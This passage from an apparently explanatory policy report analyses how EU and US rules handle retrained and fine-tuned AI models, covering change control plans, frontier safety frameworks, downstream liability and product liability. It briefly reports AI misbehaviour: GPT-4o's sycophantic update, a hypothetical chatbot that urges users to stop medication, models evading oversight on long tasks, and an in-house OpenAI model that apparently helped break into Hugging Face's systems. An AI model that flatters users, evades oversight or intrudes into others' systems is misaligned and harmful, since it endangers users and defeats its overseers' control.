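The second change is the closest to the weekly update. Suppose the rare situation is a deaf applicant who mentions a sign-language interpreter, and the new version wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people in this group instead of 2%. This change in bias could affect compliance. If the provider planned the retraining and set a limit on errors for disabled applicants, the update exceeds that limit and loses the exemption. If the provider recorded only a minimum overall accuracy, it can argue that it foresaw the update, although a regulator might reply that the provider never assessed this risk.

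The rule also has no effect until somebody notices the change. A provider that checks only average results would conclude in good faith that the update was routine. The Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release. That might reveal the problem, but only after it had affected applicants.

CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broader definition leaves room for more updates and means fewer reassessments later. CERRE's guidance proposals don't fully settle what evidence a broad assessment should need. I think the evidence should be equally broad, because otherwise a provider could gain the exemption from reassessment just by stating that it intends to retrain the model.

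Small updates can also add up, so CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. It accepts that this would increase providers' costs. A check every 13 weeks would eventually catch a persistent fault like the one in the invented update, but at 280 extra harmful answers a week, the system could have given 3,640 of them by then. CERRE otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Its members include companies that would benefit from this, such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the report's author is a university professor who takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

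Judging every change more strictly would delay improvements. If a new assessment took eight weeks, seven more weekly versions would be ready before the provider could release the first. The provider would then have to update less often, and users would spend longer with the version that makes 10,000 more errors a week.

#### Connected systems and live tests

An update can comply with its own plan and still cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's system uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses. A third vendor's system uses it to set the ward alarms that warn of deterioration, making them more sensitive for high-risk patients.

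The first vendor then recalibrates its software on newer patients, as its change control plan allows, and the software becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system's makers validated their product with the old risk scores. If some patients move from the high-risk group to a lower-risk one, their alarms will go off later, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each vendor could correctly report that it had made no substantial modification.

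Trying an update on a small share of users might reveal such problems, but the legal status of these trials is uncertain. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that an A/B test inside a live service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for real-world tests, but it requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and participants' informed consent, which few providers could manage every week.

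### Triggers for the most capable models

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. They record their risk assessments in a Model Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the Code, and is also the safety framework required by SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the interval for the Risk Reports that the policy introduced.

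| Source of the rule | Event that calls for an update | Regular interval | Main room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for models under the AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's systemic risks has been "materially undermined" | Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models | Three exceptions, described below |
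| SB 53 | Release of a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | None for the model's report; large developers review their framework at least once a year | The developer decides what counts as substantial |
| Anthropic | Changes in an individual model's risks can lead to an update between reports | A Risk Report every three to six months | One report covers many models |

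OpenAI gives three examples of events that could undermine its earlier judgement: further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. At the six-month check, it doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

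SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a substantially modified version. A developer with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

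OpenAI's framework doesn't define the phrase, so outsiders can't use it to predict which updates will lead to a new report. The lighter tests are the closest thing the framework has to a definition. The phrase has no agreed meaning elsewhere either. Anthropic, for example, has argued for transparency rules under which developers update their documentation "if models are substantially modified".

#### The choice of interval

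A company that updates a model weekly would release between 13 and 26 versions from one Anthropic-style Risk Report to the next. But more frequent reports can lead to rushed evaluations. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic (2026) says this was to avoid rushed, lower-quality attempts to bring out what a model can do. In May 2026 it also refined its approach to updates on individual models between reports.

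Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This schedule accounts for later training even when the base model stays the same, but a model updated weekly could still go three months between tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the company's own approach to severe risks, beyond its legal duties. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It isn't clear whether every retrained version of a public model has to go through OpenAI's newer staged reviews.

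#### What these triggers would miss

Suppose the weekly update is to a chatbot, and the rare situation is a user who plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The new version encourages 30% of these users to stop, up from 2%. The update added no medical knowledge, so the model's capabilities may not have materially changed. OpenAI could therefore apply the first exception at its six-month check, even though the model's behaviour had become worse.

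The definitions of risk exclude this case more clearly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses a similar threshold. The update produces 280 extra harmful answers a week, but they occur in separate conversations, so they don't count as a single incident. If the developer considered the update a substantial modification, SB 53 would require a report, but the report wouldn't have to mention the increase in harmful answers.

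The result would be different if the rare behaviour were evading human oversight during long, unattended tasks. OpenAI's framework treats loss of control as a systemic risk, so a known change of this kind could require a new assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes separate claims about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe forms of it is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

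These triggers add little burden to ordinary updates, because they require full assessments only for major changes and on fixed dates. That is reasonable for rules about catastrophes, but it leaves less severe, more frequent harms to other laws and to the developer's own testing.

### Whether a plan could cover a general-purpose model

An FDA-style plan works best when the manufacturer can list a product's uses and the ways it might fail. A general-purpose model has too many of both to list, and a vague plan such as "retrain weekly to improve answers" would permit almost any change. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no agreed baseline for judging a change.

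A developer's plan would be more useful if it listed the permitted changes to training instead of the model's uses. New data of a familiar kind might need only standard tests, while a new reward signal, a new tool or a longer memory would need a full review. Under such a plan, the GPT-4o update would have needed a full review because it added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings.

Such a plan would also have to limit combinations of changes. In the earlier reward example, three changes that were each harmless alone rewarded flattery when combined. A plan that approved each change separately would have allowed all three, but a low enough cap on the total weight given to users' ratings would have required a review before they were all made.

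The tests would still miss rare failures that nobody has listed, so the developer would have to look for them during a gradual release. If 1% of the weekly cases go to the new version, about 10 involve the rare situation and three get a seriously harmful answer. At 10%, those figures rise to about 100 and 30. The smaller trial does less damage but gives monitors only three chances to notice the fault. Running each trial for a week before full release would also take too long for a developer that updates weekly. To get this protection, the developer has to update less often or test several versions at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

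The most workable arrangement for a general-purpose model probably combines a plan for routine training changes, a periodic comparison with the last fully assessed version, and an immediate review when monitoring finds a serious change in behaviour. The periodic comparison would catch gradual drift, and the immediate review would cover harm short of catastrophe. All three depend on the developer adding each newly discovered failure to its tests.

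A full change control plan suits a specialised product built on a general-purpose model much better than it suits the model itself. The maker of a hiring system, for example, knows what the system is for and can list the groups of applicants it must treat fairly. But the maker's tests apply only to the version of the model it tested, and hosting companies sometimes change a model without telling customers. The maker therefore needs either a fixed version of the model or notice before it changes.

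## Who is responsible for a modified model

Suppose a household-goods retailer downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 harmless, accurate past exchanges with its customers. It offers the fine-tuned model in an app under its own name. The original model declined to explain how to mix cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined. The fine-tuned version usually answers directly, as the retailer's staff do. A customer with a blocked drain asks how much of two products to combine, follows the answer and spends a week in hospital.

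The retailer didn't mean to remove any refusals, and the developer never saw the retailer's copy. Each could have done something about the problem:

| | The original developer | The retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee the change | In general, because researchers have known since 2023 that harmless data can weaken refusals | Only if it knew that research or someone warned it |
| Prevent it | Before release, by testing fine-tuned copies and publishing the results | By adding refusals to its data or a filter to its app |
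| Detect it | Not without access to the copy | By giving both models the same questions before launch |
| Pay for the harm | Probably, if it is a large company | Perhaps not, unless it has insurance |

The customer could do very little, and may not even know that the app contains another company's model. The developer has more knowledge and money, but only the retailer can examine the finished product. A rule that makes one company solely responsible therefore wastes what the other could contribute.

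### Three ways to divide the responsibility

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three approaches governments could take: putting duties on the companies that modify models, putting duties on the original developers, or relying on liability law and voluntary guidance. They focus on the EU and the UK. Their definition of a modifier includes companies that change only the software around a model.

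#### Duties on the modifier

A government could require modifiers to register, test their models and document their changes. It could also forbid some kinds of training, such as fine-tuning on material about chemical weapons. A regulator could then act directly against the company that created a risk, and well-meaning companies would know what they had to do. Modifiers could build on the original developer's work, perhaps by showing only that their version stays within the limits of the developer's safety case. In the retailer's case, a short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning might have revealed the fault.

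The main difficulty is the number of companies involved. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, was used by over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year. No regulator could examine them all closely. Compliance also costs small firms more in proportion to their size, so some firms would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. A company that can modify a model only through an API may not have enough access to find or repair a fault.

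#### Duties on the original developer

The second approach would require the original developers to study how modifications could raise the risks of their models and to take precautions. They could leave a margin in their safety assessments, check who their fine-tuning customers are, limit what those customers can change and state which changes are unsafe. Original developers are far fewer than modifiers and have more money and expertise, and many already take some of these steps. One developer's tests can also inform thousands of modifiers.

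But a regulator might then have no power over a company that makes a harmful modification. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid for the parent company. Developers might also protect themselves by banning useful modifications, or by storing and monitoring customers' conversations.

Open-weight models raise a harder problem because identity checks, limits and monitoring stop working once people have downloaded the weights. If the law required developers to prevent every dangerous modification, nobody could safely publish a capable model, since OpenAI's own tests on gpt-oss brought refusals close to zero. Open-weight developers can still meet a duty to test likely modifications before release and report the results. This duty is much less demanding, though it would be harder for a university or small company to meet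 than for Google.

#### Liability law and guidance

Under general liability law, everyone must take reasonable care not to harm others. This has the advantage that lawmakers don't have to predict every risk, and companies whose models cause no harm pay no compensation. Voluntary guidance can add detail without new legislation, and courts may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care.

The injured customer has the weakest position under this approach. She would have to show that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury, but the companies hold most of the evidence. Contracts also affect who finally pays, because the developer's terms may require the retailer to cover any claims against the developer. A small company with little money may never read voluntary guidance.

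#### A combined approach

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone. They also recommend that governments that regulate original developers require them to deal with the risks of modification. Governments should then monitor whether modified models cause enough harm to justify duties on modifiers. Verified examples of such harm are scarce so far, perhaps partly because news reports rarely establish whether someone had modified the model involved.

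Williams and colleagues suggest that such duties, if they become necessary, should apply only to people who modify a model that the rules already cover. The modifier would also have to have knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly, or had another reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field or the use of a lot of compute.

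The retailer weakened its model's refusals without knowing it, so under this proposal its duties would depend largely on whether the developer had warned it. A published warning would show the retailer what to test and make ignorance a poor excuse. Without one, a company that never tests its model could be better off legally than one that tests it and finds a fault. Requiring all modifiers to test would remove the incentive not to test, but it would also bring back the burden on small firms that the proposal tries to avoid.

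### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A government might regulate only the retailer, since it deals with the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak rule of this kind can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

The model has a regulator and two companies. The generalist builds a general-purpose model and the specialist adapts it for a particular use. They act in this order:

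1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue from the finished product.
3. The generalist chooses how safe to make its model and pays for that work.
4. The specialist raises the safety level further, leaves it as it is or withdraws. If it withdraws, neither company earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and revenue rises in proportion to it. The cost to each company is the square of the safety it adds. If g is the generalist's level, s is the final level and the companies share revenue equally, their profits are

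$$U_G=\tfrac12 s-g^2,\qquad U_S=\tfrac12 s-(s-g)^2 .$$

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the next unit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens after it adds 0.25. The generalist can predict this and also contributes 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40. The generalist can contribute nothing, because the specialist still makes a small profit by doing all the required work. The generalist gives up some revenue but saves its entire cost, and comes out ahead. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The same formulas give the other results in this table:

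| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, the rule lowers safety if the specialist's minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. The paper's example uses 0.49, which lowers safety by only 0.01. A minimum of 0.60 raises safety but leaves the specialist no profit.

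Rules that bind both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits. The companies wouldn't reach that result without a rule, because neither can rely on the other. If the generalist voluntarily contributed 0.50, the specialist would add only 0.25 and keep more profit for itself. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than if it had contributed 0.25. A legal minimum prevents the specialist from adding so little, so the generalist can contribute more without that risk.

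Laufer and colleagues prove that, for this type of model, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They also prove that some pair of slightly higher minimums leaves both companies better off. They find both effects again in simulations where the companies also choose how well the product performs.

The model's assumptions limit how far the result applies to the retailer. In the model, a specialist can only add safety, and buyers pay more for a safer product. The retailer's fine-tuning reduced safety, and its customers couldn't see that the refusals had weakened. The proof also requires both companies to receive some of the revenue, but the developer of a free download may get none of the retailer's, so the result fits a paid API or a hosted fine-tuning service better. It is a good reason not to rely on a weak rule that applies only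 to the specialist, but nobody has measured the effect in a real market.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties to the original provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The information the provider must give other companies would help the retailer most. It must allow those companies to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. But the Act doesn't specifically require the provider to report how well the model's refusals persist after fine-tuning, which the retailer needed to know.

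The provider may not have to give the retailer even the basic information. If a model's licence is free and open-source and its weights are public, the Act waives the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. The waiver doesn't apply to models with systemic risk (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025). The waiver makes open release cheaper, and outsiders can examine the weights themselves, but a small retailer is unlikely to have the skills to do so.

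#### The modifier's share

The retailer used far less than a third of the original training compute, so under the Commission's test it almost certainly isn't the provider of a new model. It has separate, lighter duties for its app, such as telling people they are talking to an AI system, but these wouldn't have prevented the accident.

If a modifier becomes a provider, the Act's preamble limits its duties to the modification. The modifier can add its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. That is fair, since it can't describe data it never saw. But the retailer could describe its 20,000 customer exchanges completely and accurately without revealing that the model now refuses requests less often.

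If the original model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. A modifier that passes the compute threshold takes on similar duties for its own version. Looking only at what the modifier added makes little sense here, because new training can bring out a dangerous ability that the original model already had.

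#### Models used only in-house

These duties normally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, September 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that never leave the company. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

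The argument for covering such models relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which the law firm Freshfields lists, therefore include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product. Apollo Research argues that leading companies' in-house models generally fall under the recital because staff use them as part of systems with tools and permissions.

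On this reading, the Act probably covers a model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot, since the company relies on it to provide the chatbot, but probably not a model that only attempts mathematics problems in a sandbox. The Hugging Face case is harder, because the Act refers to how a company uses its model, and nobody at OpenAI had intended that use.

Two serious objections are that placing something on the market usually means supplying it to someone else, and that a recital can help to interpret a law but can't override its articles. Where a model is used may also matter. One of Apollo Research's four proposed readings covers systems that a developer makes available for its own use in the EU, which wouldn't obviously include a model used only in California. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of in-house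 models in Europe. Clearer wording in the Act would be safer than relying on a recital.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but an injured customer may be able to get compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The customer has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

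A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. If the customer's country is late, she generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. The court would have to apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

#### Who counts as the manufacturer

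Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the directive counts software as a product. Offering the app under its own name is probably enough to make the retailer a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. The retailer could still object that the harm came from the chatbot's advice, which is information, and that information is not a product according to the directive's preamble. The customer's best reply is that her complaint is about faulty software, and that the advice was only the result.

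Someone who fine-tunes a model and passes it on can also become its manufacturer through a substantial modification made outside the original manufacturer's control. The directive takes its test for this from product safety law, where there is a relevant rule. Hacker and Holweg discuss two candidates:

- The EU's general product safety rules ask whether the change created or increased a hazard that the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Weakened refusals could meet this test, however little compute the fine-tuning used. But if the developer's assessment had already considered fine-tuning, the modifier could argue that the change was foreseen.
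- Hacker and Holweg prefer the AI Act's concept of a substantial modification, so that a new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer. This would make the two laws consistent. But if courts combined it with the Commission's compute threshold, hardly any fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by this route. Hacker and Holweg avoid that result by adding their own check for new risks.

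The choice matters more for someone who uploads a fine-tuned model for other companies to use than for the retailer, which has put its name on the app.

#### Whether the original developer is liable too

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model inside an app could be such a component. But the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the model, the customer could claim only from the retailer. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services is less clearly exempt.

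Even if the directive covers the developer, the developer can argue that the defect came later, because the model correctly refused the dangerous request when it was released. The customer can answer that people download open weights to fine-tune them, so safety training that fails after ordinary fine-tuning was defective from the start. Hacker and Holweg think providers may be liable if they fail to guard against foreseeable alterations or warn about them. The customer's argument seems strongest if the developer knew that refusals weakened easily and published nothing about it. A clear warning would move much of the responsibility to the retailer.

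#### Updates and learning after release

A developer that keeps control of its model can be liable for defects that arise after release. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts also consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after release.

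OpenAI would therefore be responsible for an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic if the update made the product defective and caused an injury that the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm. The same would apply to a model that learned dangerous behaviour from its users, as long as the company controlled the learning.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). A substantial modification restarts the period. A company that keeps retraining a product may therefore face claims for longer than one that doesn't change its product after sale.

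#### Proving the cause and sharing the cost

The customer can ask the court to order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once she has shown that this is likely. The companies can then try to disprove this presumption.

Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing liability between the two companies by comparing the original and modified models. Suppose an expert puts the customer's question to each model 200 times. If the original gives two dangerous answers and the fine-tuned version gives 60, the modification is the likely cause and the retailer should pay. If the original already gives 20, both companies may have contributed. The customer could then claim the full amount from either company, which protects her if the retailer goes bankrupt,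 and the companies would settle their shares between themselves.

This comparison is practical for open weights, because the original usually remains available. A hosted model may have changed since the accident, so companies would need to keep old versions. The comparison is also biased against the modifier, because it measures how the original behaved before fine-tuning, not how easily its refusals could break. A developer could sell a model with very fragile safety training and still do well in the comparison. Experts could correct for this by fine-tuning several similar models on the retailer's data. If those models kept their refusals, the original model's weakness would be part of the cause.

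### Harms that the directive leaves out

The new rules cover death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or damage to someone's reputation. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

People who suffer these harms have to rely mainly on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. Suppose the retailer's chatbot tells customers that a named plumber is a thief. A court might respond as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in 2013, after Google's search box had suggested defamatory words alongside people's names. It held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew of the problem. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat generative AI similarly, including models that someone else has fine-tuned. If they do, the retailer would have a clear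 duty to act after the plumber complained, but the plumber would have a harder case for the period before the complaint. Courts might use the AI Act's requirements to help decide how much care the retailer should have taken.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases like this, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Product liability and national law can both apply when a chatbot causes harm, so Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026) go too far when they write in *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* that nobody is now legally responsible. They are right, however, that many victims would struggle to prove their case.

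In September 2026, four members of the European Parliament called for a new AI Liability Act, as Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reported. The Parliament debated the question on 22 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to pay for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. The Commission defended withdrawing the earlier liability proposal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

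The centre-right's argument is weak on compensation, which the AI Act doesn't provide. A better reason to wait is that the new product liability rules are only just taking effect, and experience with them would show where claims fail. But some gaps are already visible. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member from the Netherlands, wants a liability act to cover the development and testing of AI as well as finished products. This would matter to a European company in Hugging Face's position, because the product liability directive compensates only individuals. The company would have to claim under other law, usually by proving that the developer was at fault.
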